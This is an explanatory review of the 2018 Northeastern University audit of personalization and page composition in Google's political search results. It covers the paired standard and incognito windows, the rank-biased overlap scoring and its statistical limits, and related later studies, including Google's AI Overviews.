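# The 2018 Audit of Google's Political Search Results by Robertson, Lazer and Wilson

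## Why the audit was done and how the pages were collected

In *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (2018), Ronald Robertson, David Lazer and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University measured what Google Search returns for political queries and how much the results depend on who is searching. Between 19 January and 17 February 2017, around the start of Donald Trump's presidency, they ran a list of searches inside the browsers of 187 people in the United States. Each search ran simultaneously in an ordinary window and a private one. On average, the two pages differed little. The differences were larger for people logged in to a Google account, and they varied with the query and the date. The researchers also catalogued the components of the pages, which included much more than links.

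### Two worries about search engines

The phrase "filter bubble" comes from Eli Pariser of the advocacy group MoveOn.org, whose book of that name came out in May 2011. In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser defined it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", put together by the filters that websites apply to each visitor. He got the idea from a Google blog post announcing that search was now personalized for everyone. He had assumed that Google showed all users the same results, but when he and a friend tried the same search, their pages were almost entirely different. Such filters favor what a person is likely to click, which Pariser argued is a poor guide to what that person needs to know. In politics, the fear is that people mostly see what fits their existing beliefs.

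Comparing two friends' search results is a weak test of personalization. The results may differ because the friends live in different cities or searched ten minutes apart.

The other worry is about the order of the results, and it would remain even if everyone saw the same page. The psychologist Robert Epstein had studied it with Ronald Robertson, who also worked on the audit. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the first three, each with 102 eligible voters from the San Diego area, people researched the 2010 Australian election, which few of them could have had views about. They read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rated both, and said how they would vote. They then had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine that gave everyone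 the same 30 real results, spread over five pages, in different orders. One group saw the pages favorable to Gillard first, another saw the pages favorable to Abbott first, and a control group got a ranking that favored neither. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions about the candidates again.

Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more. That number is easy to misread because it is the percentage increase in the number of people who choose the favored side. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same measure on topics other than elections. In one of their experiments, the number of people in the two biased groups who chose the view their ranking favored rose from 124 of 246 before searching to 155 after. That is a shift of 25% on this measure, but about 13 percentage points of the group. The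 participants had said they held no strong beliefs on the subject.

Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* gave two reasons for caution about the experiment in India: many voters do not use search engines to learn about candidates, and the effect may not be equally strong for every undecided voter. The laboratory effect has held up in repeat experiments. In one based on the 2015 British election, described in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), including Lazer and Wilson, found a shift of 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in the experiment they were repeating.

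These experiments don't show whether Google's own rankings favor anyone, because the experimenters built the slant into a search engine they controlled. The 2018 study is an audit, and Epstein and colleagues explained that an audit can identify what an algorithm is doing, but that it takes a behavioral experiment to learn how that affects people.

### Earlier audits of Google

Algorithm audits take their method from research on hiring discrimination. Social scientists varied one thing about an applicant, such as race, and checked whether that changed the chance of a callback. They could do this without knowing how the employer decided. In an algorithm audit, the researcher likewise controls the inputs to a closed computer system and compares the outputs. For a search engine, the input of interest is the person searching, and the output is the results page.

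In 2013 Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, including Lazer and Wilson, published *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, which Robertson and colleagues believe was the first such audit of Google Search. The team had to account for noise, meaning differences between two pages that have nothing to do with who is searching. Google keeps updating its index, its data centers can return different results for the same query, and it tests variations on some users. One search can also affect the next. When the team searched for "hawaii" from a Boston address and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the second page included results about the chain in Hawaii. This carry-over faded after ten minutes.

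To limit noise, the team waited eleven minutes between queries. They sent each query from all their accounts at the same moment, to one fixed Google address and normally from a single block of network addresses. They measured the remaining noise by giving one account in every experiment an exact twin, since any difference between the twins' results had to be noise. They counted only differences above that level as personalization.

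To see what real users get, the team paid 200 Google users on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to run 80 searches each through a relay server. Each time a user's query passed through the server, two new accounts ran the same query. The users' results differed from the new accounts' results more often than the new accounts' results differed from each other. The team attributed that excess, 11.7% of results on average, to personalization. In an extended version of the study, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) reported the same figure for Google and 15.8% for Microsoft's Bing. Results near the top of the page changed least. The researchers checked the most personalized Google results by hand and found that most of the differences, such as links to different branches of a store, were due to location.

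Hannák and colleagues then built accounts that differed in a single respect to find out what triggers personalization. Only being logged in and the location of the IP address made a measurable difference. The age and gender listed on the account, the browser, past searches, past clicks and sites visited did not. In one test, they assigned each of ten accounts its own news site, such as Fox News. Every account ran six news queries four times a day for 30 days and clicked its assigned site whenever it appeared in the top ten results. On average, the clicking did not move the site up. This result fits poorly with Pariser's claim that past clicks determine the filtering, although Hannák and colleagues noted that their method could show that personalization occurs but not that it is absent.

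*Location, Location, Location* (2015), by Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, again including Lazer and Wilson, measured how Google's results vary with location. The team sent false GPS coordinates to the mobile version of Google and ran 240 queries from 59 places: 22 states, 22 counties in Ohio, and 15 voting districts about a mile apart in and around Cleveland. Results differed more as distance grew, but how much they differed depended heavily on the query. For local terms such as "school" or "hospital", between 18% and 34% of results varied with location. For politicians' names and controversial topics, the differences were so close to the noise level that the team hesitated to call them personalization. The team also compared the voting districts on 25 demographic features, including income and ethnic composition, but none explained which districts got similar results.

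Robertson and colleagues saw several gaps in this work. Earlier audits had collected pages indirectly. In 2013, for instance, Google's encrypted service blocked connections through the relay server, so the paid users searched over an unencrypted connection, where Google turned off some personalization. A pilot test suggested that this made little difference. Most audits had also looked at only some of the blocks that make up a modern result page. And the usual measures of difference gave a change at the bottom of the page as much weight as one at the top, which the new personalization score was meant to correct.

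Lazer co-authored all these audits and the later ones that built on them. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, studied the partisan lean of the results using the same 187 participants. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, compared what people see on Google with what they engage with.

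### From recruitment to saved pages

The team advertised for participants on 19, 20 and 27 January and 3, 10 and 17 February 2017. (The paper gives the 19th as the date of the inauguration, which took place on the 20th.) Between 14 and 46 people joined in each round. Of the final sample, 74% came from Prolific and 26% from CrowdFlower, two websites that pay people to take part in studies and do small tasks. Only users in the United States could see the advertisements.

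Participants first filled in a survey on their background, internet habits, party and political leaning. In it, they also reported which services of Alphabet, Google's parent company, they used at least once a week. They gave their opinion of Trump in two ways, as a choice between positive and negative and on a scale from -5 to +5. They then installed an extension for Google's Chrome browser and entered a code that linked their searches to their survey answers.

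The extension carried 21 root queries, all potentially related to the inauguration:

| Category | Root queries |
|---|---|
| US president | 2017 US President; US President |
| Inauguration | Trump inauguration; inauguration; President inauguration |
| Political party | Democrat; Republican; Independent |
| Political ideology | liberal; moderate; conservative |
| Political actors | Donald; Trump; Donald Trump; Mike; Pence; Mike Pence |
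| Foreign entities | China; Russia; Putin; UN |

The extension opened two windows on the participant's computer, one standard and one incognito (Chrome's name for private browsing). To search for a root query such as "China", it opened a tab in each window, ran both searches at the same time, saved a copy of each page, and closed the tabs. Meanwhile, it collected the four suggestions that Google's autocomplete offered for "China" and added them to the end of the queue, to be searched in the same way. Each root query thus produced five pairs of pages, and the 21 root queries produced 105 pairs.

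Because the suggestions came from Google, participants did not all search for the same terms. "China" produced 69 different suggestions across the sample, while "2017 US President" produced the same four for everyone. This variation complicates comparisons between people, but not comparisons within a pair, where both windows always ran the same searches. Robertson and colleagues conceded that some suggestions had no clear connection to the inauguration.

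The audit collected 15,337 pairs of pages, 3,624 from root queries and 11,713 from suggestions. If all 187 people had finished all 105 searches, there would have been 19,635 pairs, so about a fifth are missing. Most of the missing pairs are from suggestions, as you would expect if some people stopped early, because the suggestions came last in the queue. Robertson and colleagues have published their code, summary data and the extension's source, but withheld the saved pages to protect the participants' privacy.

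### Who the participants were

The participants' mean age was 32. Women made up 46% of the sample, 66% of participants were white, and 44% had at least a bachelor's degree. Half described themselves as liberal and 47% as Democrats. Only 22% had a positive opinion of Trump, when his approval rating in Gallup's national polls averaged 42.3%. Google was the preferred search engine for 88% of participants, and Chrome was the preferred browser for 82%.

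This sample does not represent American voters. The participants were fairly young, left-leaning people who did paid tasks online and were willing to let a stranger's software search from their browser. This matters less for the basic question of whether a person's standard page differs from their private page, since both pages come from the same person. It matters a great deal for any claim about Trump's supporters, since there were only about 41 of them, spread over six dates.

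The more than 30,000 saved pages came from only 187 browsers, each of which supplied 82 pairs of pages on average. Pairs from one browser share that person's account, history and location, so a finding about kinds of people is based on at most 187 cases, although a finding about kinds of queries can draw on thousands of pages.

### What the paired windows compare

Both windows ran the same query at the same moment, on the same machine and from the same network address, so changes in Google's index over time could not easily produce a difference between them. The windows differed in their cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize a returning browser. The standard window had the participant's cookies, and with them any Google login and whatever history Google had attached to that browser. The incognito window started without those cookies.

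Because the two windows shared a network address, they also shared an approximate location. If Google tailored a page to Cleveland, it could do so in both windows, and the comparison would not detect it. The audit therefore does not measure the effect of location, which had produced the largest differences in 2013. This omission probably matters little for political queries, since location had little effect on the results for politicians and controversial topics in 2015.

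Robertson and colleagues did not wait eleven minutes between searches either, because 105 queries would then have tied up a participant's computer for about 19 hours. They reasoned that carry-over between searches should affect both windows equally, since both ran the same queries in the same order, and Google's documentation indicated the same. A more serious omission is the lack of a twin account like the one used in 2013. The extension opened only one incognito window, so the audit could not measure how much two identical windows would have differed by chance.

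The comparison also depends on incognito mode working as Google describes. The researchers cite Google's statement on its privacy page that Chrome "won't share existing cookies with sites you visit in incognito", and add that it is unclear precisely what this means. If Google could still recognize a participant by other means, such as the network address, the private page would also have been somewhat personalized, and the two pages would look more alike than they should.

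## How personalization was scored and how much was found

Robertson and colleagues extracted the links in order from each pair of pages and scored how much the two lists differed, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no links in common. They called this score personalization. Scores were low overall, but higher for people logged in to Google. The findings about politics and dates are weaker than they look, mainly because they depend on small groups of people.

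### The personalization score

The personalization score is 1 minus rank-biased overlap (RBO). Webber, Moffat and Zobel proposed RBO in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010) to compare ranked lists that are incomplete or share only some items, such as two search engines' results for the same query.

To calculate it, you go down both lists one rank at a time. At each depth d, you take the first d links of each list, count how many the lists share, and divide by d. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, call this fraction the agreement, written A_d. If one list begins X, Y, Z and the other begins Y, X, Z, the agreement is 0 at depth 1 and 1 at depths 2 and 3. RBO is a weighted average of the agreement at every depth:

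RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + p³·A₄ + …)

The number p lies between 0 and 1. Each depth counts p times as much as the one before it, so a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the page. The factor 1 − p makes the weights add up to 1.

Robertson and colleagues chose p to match how people click. In data from January 2017, the first 13 results received 80.4% of clicks, and 13 was also the average number of components on the audit's pages. With p set to 0.938, the first 13 ranks carry 80.4% of the weight. (The first 13 terms of the formula carry only 56%, but the top 13 links also count towards the agreement at every greater depth.) The match holds only at rank 13, and the score puts less weight on the top results than real clicks would. The researchers cite evidence that the top three results get more than half of all clicks, but the formula gives them about 40% of the weight.

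The formula assumes that the lists never end. Corsi and Urbano note that for real lists, researchers typically report an extrapolated score, which assumes that the agreement at the last rank continues forever. Robertson and colleagues don't say which version they used, but they must have made some such correction, because without one, two identical lists of 13 links would get a personalization score of 0.44 instead of 0.

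Here is what the formula gives for two lists that are identical except for one change:

| Change | Score, endless lists | Score, 13 links, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Links at ranks 1 and 2 swap places | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Links at ranks 9 and 10 swap places | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| New link at rank 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| New link at rank 10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Swapping the top two links counts 15 times as much as swapping the links at ranks 9 and 10. A new link counts for more than a swap because it lowers the agreement at every depth from its own rank down, while a swap lowers it at only one depth. The effect is the same whether the new link replaces the old one or pushes everything below it down a place.

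Earlier audits often used the Jaccard index, which is the number of links that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. It would ignore both swaps and treat the two new links as equally important. In practice, the choice of measure mattered less than this suggests. Across the audit's paired pages, RBO had a correlation of 0.739 with the Jaccard index and −0.656 with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other.

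The score does not measure political direction. If a Fox News article ranks first and a CNN article second in someone's standard window, and they appear in the reverse order in the private window, the score is 0.062. It would be the same if the two windows were swapped. A person whose results leaned further towards their own party could therefore have the same score as someone whose results leaned away from it. Robertson and colleagues needed a separate measure to study partisan lean.

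### How much the paired pages differed

Robertson and colleagues describe personalization as "relatively low" but give no overall average in the text. The axes on their charts of group averages are labeled no higher than 0.3, which gives a rough idea of the averages' size. For comparison, a single new link at the top of the page would score about 0.2.

Standard and incognito pages also had similar numbers of components. Both averaged 14.9, counting the individual cards within a block, with no significant difference between them. The number differed in 15.3% of pairs, and by four or more in 6.5%. Google's side bar appeared in only one of the two windows in 1.3% of pairs.

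Some of these differences were probably noise. The audit had no duplicate window to measure this noise, so the score combines it with personalization. In one test, Hannák and colleagues ran 120 queries a day for a week in two browsers with no history. Both got almost exactly the same links, with an average Jaccard index of 0.998. The order of the links varied more. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two lists are in the same order, averaged 0.88. RBO is sensitive to order, so these chance differences would have affected it.

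*The Matter of Chance* (Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa, 2021) examined such differences on a larger scale. In February 2020, about 200 automated browsers with no history sent four queries about the US election to six search engines, with about 33 of the browsers using Google. All the browsers searched at the same moment from a data center in Frankfurt, and the software cleared their cookies after every search. Browsers using the same engine still got different results. For "us elections", only the Chrome browsers using Yahoo all got the same top ten links. Each machine had its own network address, which might account for some of the variation, although all the addresses came from one range. Urman and colleagues list the 2018 audit among the studies that largely overlooked this kind of randomness.

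Noise tends to make two pages look more different, so the conclusion that personalization was low still holds, and the true level was, if anything, lower than the scores. But nobody can tell from the audit how much of the measured difference was personalization. For people who were not logged in, it could have been very little.

Robertson and colleagues point out another limit, that the audit covered only desktop Google. They accepted carry-over between searches partly because they saw it as part of how people experience personalization. They wanted to observe real accounts with real histories, which artificial accounts cannot fully reproduce.

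*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022), a later study with artificial users, found larger differences. Economists at the University of St. Gallen and the London School of Economics created 150 automated users in 25 American cities and ran them from October 2020 to February 2021. The users built up browsing histories and entered the same election queries every day without logging in. On average, two users shared about six of eight results. Users who had visited their assigned websites more often saw more of those sites on their first page of results.

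The economists suggested that they found stronger personalization than the 2018 audit partly because the election produced so much news and so many searches. A simpler reason to expect a larger figure is that they compared different users, mostly in different cities, while the audit compared two windows on one computer. Their measure of similarity therefore reflects both location and browsing history, and location mattered more in the published version of the study. Matter and Hodler (2025), in *Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election*, reported strong evidence that results differed ideologically between places, but only limited evidence that they differed between users in the same place with different partisan browsing habits.

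The effect of browsing history is harder to reconcile with the audit. Google may have been able to recognize participants in the incognito window too. The economists gave each automated user a unique device fingerprint, a combination of technical details such as browser version and screen size that can identify a machine. The audit's two windows ran on the same machine and would have shared most of these details. This explanation is a guess, because the economists' study didn't separate the effect of fingerprints from that of cookies.

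### Logging in and using Google's services

Personalization scores were 19.3% higher for participants logged in to a Google account than for those who were not. This difference is relative, so if the average score without a login were 0.100, the average with one would be 0.119. That gap would be about a third as large as the effect of swapping the top two links. The 19.3% figure is not comparable to the 11.7% that Hannák and colleagues reported, which was a percentage of search results.

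Nobody assigned the participants to log in or out. People who stay logged in may use Google more, or have longer histories attached to their browsers, and either could raise their scores. But logging in changed the results in Hannák and colleagues' controlled tests, so it probably explains at least part of the gap. Noise may make the gap look smaller than it is. If half of the average score were noise, the relative difference in actual personalization would be about twice as large as the measured one.

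Scores also rose slightly with the number of Google services that people used regularly. The correlation was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In their discussion, Robertson and colleagues call personalization "substantially higher" for people who used more of these services, but this is an overstatement, since the correlation accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in scores.

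The researchers then looked at eight services one at a time. For each one, among people who did not use it regularly, those who were logged in had significantly higher personalization scores. Among regular users of Google Docs, Drive and Maps, the difference between logged-in and logged-out people was not significant. (A difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The usual cutoff is a probability, or p-value, below 0.05.) The researchers took this to mean that regular use of services containing very personal data goes with more personalization, whether or not the person is logged in. The evidence for this is weak. The p-value for Maps was close to the cutoff, at 0.07, and failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. The researchers also report no test of whether the effect of logging in was smaller for regular users.

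### Counting pages as if they were people

A more general problem is that the significance tests treat each pair of pages as a separate case. The test for login compares every case in one group with every case in the other, and its statistic is the number of times the first has the higher score. If the cases were the 187 people, there would be at most 93 × 94 = 8,742 comparisons. The reported statistic is about 15.2 million, which is possible only if the cases are the 15,337 pairs of pages.

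Pairs from the same browser tend to have similar scores, so treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The size of this effect depends on how much people differ from each other, which Robertson and colleagues do not report.

If stable differences between people account for a tenth of the variation in scores, then with 82 pairs per person the tests would overstate the amount of independent evidence about ninefold, and the margins of error would be about a third of their proper width. The statistic for differences by Trump rating would fall from 180.7 to roughly 20. The threshold for significance on an 11-point scale is 18.3, so the result would be only barely significant. If the proportion were a fifth, the statistic would fall to about 10.5, which is not significant.

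One standard way to deal with this is to use a mixed-effects model, which allows for repeated comparisons involving the same browser. Urman and colleagues did so when they compared each browser with many others. The simplest remedy for the 2018 audit would be to average each person's scores and compare the 187 averages.

### Differences between queries

Comparisons between queries are less vulnerable to this problem, because all participants had the same list of root queries. The researchers pooled the pages for each root query with those for its autocomplete suggestions. Personalization was highest for "republican", "moderate" and "China". Logging in appeared to matter more than any other characteristic for every root query.

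For "China", the researchers offered two possible explanations, that Google suggested an unusually wide variety of further searches and that the pages contained an unusual number of maps. Variety alone can't make paired pages differ, since both windows ran the same search. It could matter only if some of the suggestions were for searches that Google personalizes more.

Noise could also explain some of the differences between queries. Urman and colleagues found that results for "donald trump" were generally less stable than results for "joe biden" or "bernie sanders", even though their browsers gave the search engines no basis for personalizing results. A high personalization score for a query may therefore mean only that its results change a lot.

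Scores also varied with a suggestion's position in Google's list, with pages for the second suggestion scoring 26.7% higher than pages for the first. The researchers thought the second position might be important in the autocomplete algorithm but had no data to test this. The number of words in a query had no significant correlation with the score, and the number of characters had a correlation of only 0.05.

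### Differences by politics and date

Democrats, Republicans and others had similar personalization scores overall (p = 0.87). The tests exaggerate certainty by counting thousands of pages as separate cases, so the lack of a significant difference between the parties is fairly persuasive. However, the scores measure only the amount of personalization, so Democrats' and Republicans' results could have changed equally in opposite political directions.

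Personalization did appear to vary with opinions of Trump. People who rated him −1 or +1 on a scale from −5 to +5 had higher scores than people who gave any other rating. Robertson and colleagues found this intriguing because people with similarly weak preferences had been the easiest to influence in earlier experiments on biased rankings. It would be concerning if search engines personalized most for the people who are easiest to sway. But with 187 people spread over 11 ratings, each rating had an average of 17 people, so a few with unusual browsers could have produced the result. The researchers could not explain why Google would treat these people differently, and a higher score would not mean that the search results they saw were biased.

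The daily results show how unstable comparisons between small groups can be. The parties differed significantly on four of the six collection dates, but not overall. Each round had only 14 to 46 participants, so a party could be represented by a handful of people. On 20 January, people with a negative opinion of Trump had marginally higher scores than people with a positive one, but there was no significant difference on the other five dates. Even if there is no real difference, six tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result.

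Scores were highest on 20 January, at 37.6% above those of 17 February, the last day of collection. Because of their dating error, Robertson and colleagues place this peak on the day after the inauguration, but it fell on inauguration day, as the U.S. Senate's *58th Inaugural Ceremonies* page confirms. The gap between logged-in and logged-out people was also widest, at 39%, on what the researchers call the day of the inauguration, apparently meaning 20 January.

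The corrected date fits their suggestion that breaking news affected the results. They proposed that either Google's algorithms or the pages available to those algorithms had changed. News could also have increased the noise, because two simultaneous searches are more likely to reach data centers with different versions of the index when articles appear every few minutes. In that case, the peak would have little to do with who was searching.

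The decline might also reflect who took part. Each round had new participants, so the audit never measured the same person on two dates. A changing mix of logged-in and logged-out participants can't fully explain the decline, because scores fell within both groups. The decline was steeper for people who were logged in, with a correlation between score and date of −0.131, compared with −0.077 for the rest. It was also steeper for Republicans (−0.142) than for Democrats (−0.101), and the researchers inferred from this that Republicans had the largest increase around the inauguration. That inference is shaky because each round had so few Republicans. The researchers acknowledged that they had no data from before the inauguration period or after 17 February, so they could not say what a normal level would be.

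Robertson and colleagues recognized that comparing groups of people differed from comparing one person's two windows. To compare groups, they had to assume that they could combine scores from different days and combine a root query with its suggestions. For future work, they recommended matching members of different parties who live in the same region and running the same searches in their browsers at the same time. They expected recruiting and coordinating the participants to be difficult.

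## What the result pages were made of

In early 2017, about two-thirds of the components the audit found on Google's result pages were plain links, but most pages opened with an answer box or a row of news cards. Robertson and colleagues recorded which components appeared, their positions on the page and the websites they linked to. They did not check whether the answers were correct or whether anyone read them. Later studies have examined both questions. Google has since put AI-written summaries at the top of many pages.

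### From ten links to fourteen components

Google's result pages began as lists of ten blue links. *Google the Gatekeeper* (Gleason, Hu and colleagues, 2023) dates the main additions: images, maps, news and videos among the ordinary results in 2007, facts from Google's Knowledge Graph in 2012, and featured snippets, which display a passage from a web page above the link to it, in 2014. Oliveira and Lopes (2023) examined 5,653 archived Google pages in *The Evolution of Web Search User Interfaces* and found that most of the new features arrived after 2010.

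Robertson and colleagues sorted everything in the main column into 14 types of component. Some components have several parts, such as the cards in a row of news, and the researchers counted these too. Across both windows they found 456,923 components and subcomponents. The shortest page had 7 and the longest had 25. These were the main types:

| Component | What it looks like | Number |
|---|---|---|
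| Plain link | A page's title and address, with a short summary | 307,275 |
| News cards | A horizontal row of cards, each with one article | 49,188 |
| Tweets | A heading that links to a Twitter account, above a row of its tweets | 32,429 |
| Answer box | A direct answer, such as a fact or a definition | 9,029 |
| People also ask | A list of related questions that unfold to show answers | 7,050 |
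| News triplet | One article with a picture, and two smaller links below it | 3,637 |
| Related searches | Suggestions for further searches | not given |

The other seven were images, videos, maps, cards for places, a second kind of suggested search, and two variants of the plain link. Plain links still averaged ten per page, so the new components had mostly supplemented these links instead of replacing them.

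The paper calls answer boxes "knowledge" components. The category seems to include both answers that Google supplies itself and featured snippets, which later studies count separately. It excludes Google's side bar, which appeared on about 69% of pages and typically shows a picture, a summary (often from Wikipedia) and a list of facts. The audit did not analyze the side bar's contents.

### What came first

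The researchers used only the standard browser windows to work out which components appeared where. Answer boxes held 35% of first positions and news cards 29.8%. Plain links filled most of the ranks below. When a page had tweets, they typically appeared in the top three ranks, and suggested searches almost always came last.

The 35% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's counts. There were 9,029 answer boxes on about 30,700 pages, so at most 29% of pages could have had one. Either the private windows had noticeably fewer answer boxes than the standard ones, which the researchers don't mention, or the two figures were counted differently. Either way, many pages began with an answer box.

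The mix also depended on the query. Tweets appeared most often for "Donald Trump" and its autocomplete suggestions, and less often for "Mike Pence". The researchers thought Trump's tweeting habits might be the reason. Answer boxes appeared most often for the names of parties and ideologies. Many of these names, such as "liberal", "moderate" and "independent", are also ordinary English words. Dictionary.com and grammar-monster.com were among the sites that answer boxes linked to most, so many of the boxes were probably definitions rather than statements about politics.

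Paired pages had nearly equal numbers of components, but the types of components could still differ. The researchers did not report how often this happened. The personalization score could miss such a difference because it compares lists of links, and the researchers could not extract a link from most answer boxes.

### Where the links led

The researchers reduced each link to its domain, such as cnn.com. The top 20% of domains, 724 of them, accounted for 96.1% of all appearances. Part of this concentration came from the audit's design. Nearly everyone ran the same root queries in two windows, so a site that ranked for "China" could appear more than 300 times, while a site that ranked only for one person's autocomplete suggestion might appear twice. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated Google's results are across everything people search for.

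Wikipedia had the largest share of plain links at 8.7%, followed by The New York Times at 4.2% and Twitter at 3.0%. The embedded tweets mostly linked back to Twitter, but they also linked to sites that were not among the most common in other types of results, including Conservative Review and the Kremlin's English-language site.

News cards and news triplets do much the same job, but their leading sources differed:

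| Position | News cards | News triplets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York Times, 6.5% | New York Times, 10.5% |
| 2 | CNN, 6.4% | CNN, 5.8% |
| 3 | Fox News, 3.7% | NPR, 4.6% |
| 4 | Washington Post, 2.8% | Telegraph, 4.3% |
| 5 | NBC News, 2.8% | ABC News, 4.1% |

News cards and triplets appeared for similar root queries, so the researchers ruled out the queries as the cause of the differences in sources and inferred that Google used different algorithms to fill the two components. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Seven of the top ten sources were the same for both. Triplets were also much rarer, and the researchers did not match them with news cards by date or exact query, so a few busy news days could have produced some of the differences.

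In *Searching for Elected Officials* (2025), Wan, Guo and colleagues, including Robertson and Lazer, used a far larger set of searches to study how concentrated results were among domains. They searched for members of the US House of Representatives every day from September to December 2020, from all 435 congressional districts and Washington, D.C., and collected 20.1 million result pages. Seven domains, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64.2% of the results.

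Results from a few domains can still come from many authors, since a site like Twitter hosts separate accounts for many politicians. Google favored social media accounts, government pages and personal websites that the politicians controlled over news coverage. Someone who looked up a representative would therefore have seen a lot of material from that representative. Among news sources, Google favored local outlets over national ones and reliable outlets over unreliable ones. Wan and colleagues found no significant difference in partisanship between the results for Democrats and those for Republicans. Searches for the same member on the same day gave similar results from different places.

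### Answers without links, and answers with errors

Robertson and colleagues could not extract a source link for 65.5% of answer boxes. Wikipedia accounted for another 12.2%, more than a third of the boxes where they found a link. The researchers took links only from a box's title, so they may have missed some elsewhere in the box. Other boxes, such as definitions that Google supplies itself, may have had no outside page to link to. Although a missing link does not make an answer wrong, the figure suggests that people often got an answer without a prominent link for checking it.

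What Google places at the top of a results page also affects the websites that would otherwise have come first. Gleason and colleagues cite an experiment by McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017) in which removing Wikipedia-based answers and panels from Google's pages raised the rate at which people visited Wikipedia from 11.1% to 20.5%.

Robertson and colleagues also worried about errors. Journalists had recently documented answer boxes with false or controversial content, including one about whether Barack Obama was planning a coup. The first result gets a disproportionate share of clicks and attention, and answer boxes and news cards held nearly two-thirds of first positions, so the researchers concluded that such errors had probably reached many people.

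The audit supports only the part of this argument about position. The researchers did not record what people clicked or read, and they did not check whether the answer boxes they collected were accurate. The coup example also came from a question, while the root queries were names and short phrases, so the frequency of answer boxes for "conservative" is weak evidence of their frequency for a question about a coup.

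Gleason and colleagues, including Robertson and Wilson, later measured clicks on Google's result pages. A browser extension recorded volunteers' Google searches from April to December 2020, and the team analyzed 477,485 result pages from 1,756 people. They paired very similar queries for which one result page began with a particular component and the other with a plain link. They then adjusted for other differences between the pages, such as their topics.

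Direct answers reduced the chance that a person clicked on anything by 12.1 percentage points, and featured snippets reduced it by 6.5 points. People also stayed on the page 10.9 seconds longer with direct answers and 3.7 seconds longer with featured snippets, as you would expect if many of them read the answer and stopped there. News stories at the top had no clear effect on clicks, so the two components that dominated first place in 2017 may affect people quite differently. The estimate for direct answers comes from only 345 matched pairs, so its size is uncertain.

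*Searching for Representation* (2021), an audit by Lurie and Mulligan, found that about 10% of top Google results were likely to mislead people looking for their member of Congress. According to Gleason and colleagues, 70% of the misleading results were in featured snippets. This supports the 2018 worry about answer boxes, at least for this kind of search.

### Partisan wording under the links

Google displays short summaries, or snippets, under even plain links, and people may read them without clicking. Hu, Jiang and colleagues, including Robertson and Wilson, studied these snippets in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (2019). In October 2018, they ran 88,745 searches for partisan phrases, politicians' names and the autocomplete suggestions for both, then compared each snippet with the page it came from.

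To measure partisanship, they built a list of words and two-word phrases from speeches and letters by 20 Democrats and 19 Republicans. Each phrase got the score

(R − D) / (R + D)

where R and D are how frequently Republicans and Democrats used it. A phrase that only Republicans used scores 1, and one that only Democrats used scores −1. "Death tax" scored 0.98 and "climate crisis" scored −0.91. The score of a text was the average over the strongly partisan phrases in it, leaving out the words of the query.

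Between 54% and 58% of snippets were more partisan than their pages, depending on how many phrases the researchers included. Another 19% to 24% leaned the opposite way from their pages. The pattern was similar for left-leaning and right-leaning queries. Hu and colleagues thought it very unlikely that Google intended this. Google's software tends to take text from near the top of a page, where journalists often put partisan terms and quotations.

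These percentages cover only the 17% to 33% of cases in which both the snippet and the page contained a strongly partisan phrase. Amplified snippets made up somewhere between 9% and 19% of all snippets.

Averaging could also produce much of the effect. A typical snippet had one or two partisan phrases, while a typical page had 30 to 52. If a page uses ten phrases that score 0.9 and ten that score −0.9, the page scores 0, but a snippet with only one of those phrases scores 0.9 or −0.9. A passage chosen at random would therefore often look more partisan than its page. Hu and colleagues did not report a comparison with random passages, so it is unclear how much Google's choice of text adds. They also did not test whether the snippets affected readers.

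### AI Overviews

Since 2024, Google has placed an AI Overview above the other results for some searches. Google's Gemini model generates the overview from retrieved web pages, and it normally includes links to them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of health answers, puts the number of people who use AI Overviews each month at 2.5 billion.

How often an AI Overview appears depends heavily on the search. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used browsing records from 900 American adults for March 2025. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran several sets of queries in late 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026.

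| Study | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | All Google searches by the panel | 18% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Representative sample of real queries | 51.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Trending queries | 8.1% |
| Grossman and colleagues | "What is the politician [name] known for?" | 93.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries about politics | 7.5% |

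The two figures for politics differ because the studies used very different searches. Grossman and colleagues asked full questions about members of Congress and the candidates they had defeated, while Xu and colleagues used trending queries. In the trending data, 64.7% of questions produced an AI Overview, compared with 9.5% of other queries. The rate for two-word queries was 3.4%. The audit's root queries were one to three words long, so the same searches might produce few AI Overviews today, but a voter who typed a full question would probably get one.

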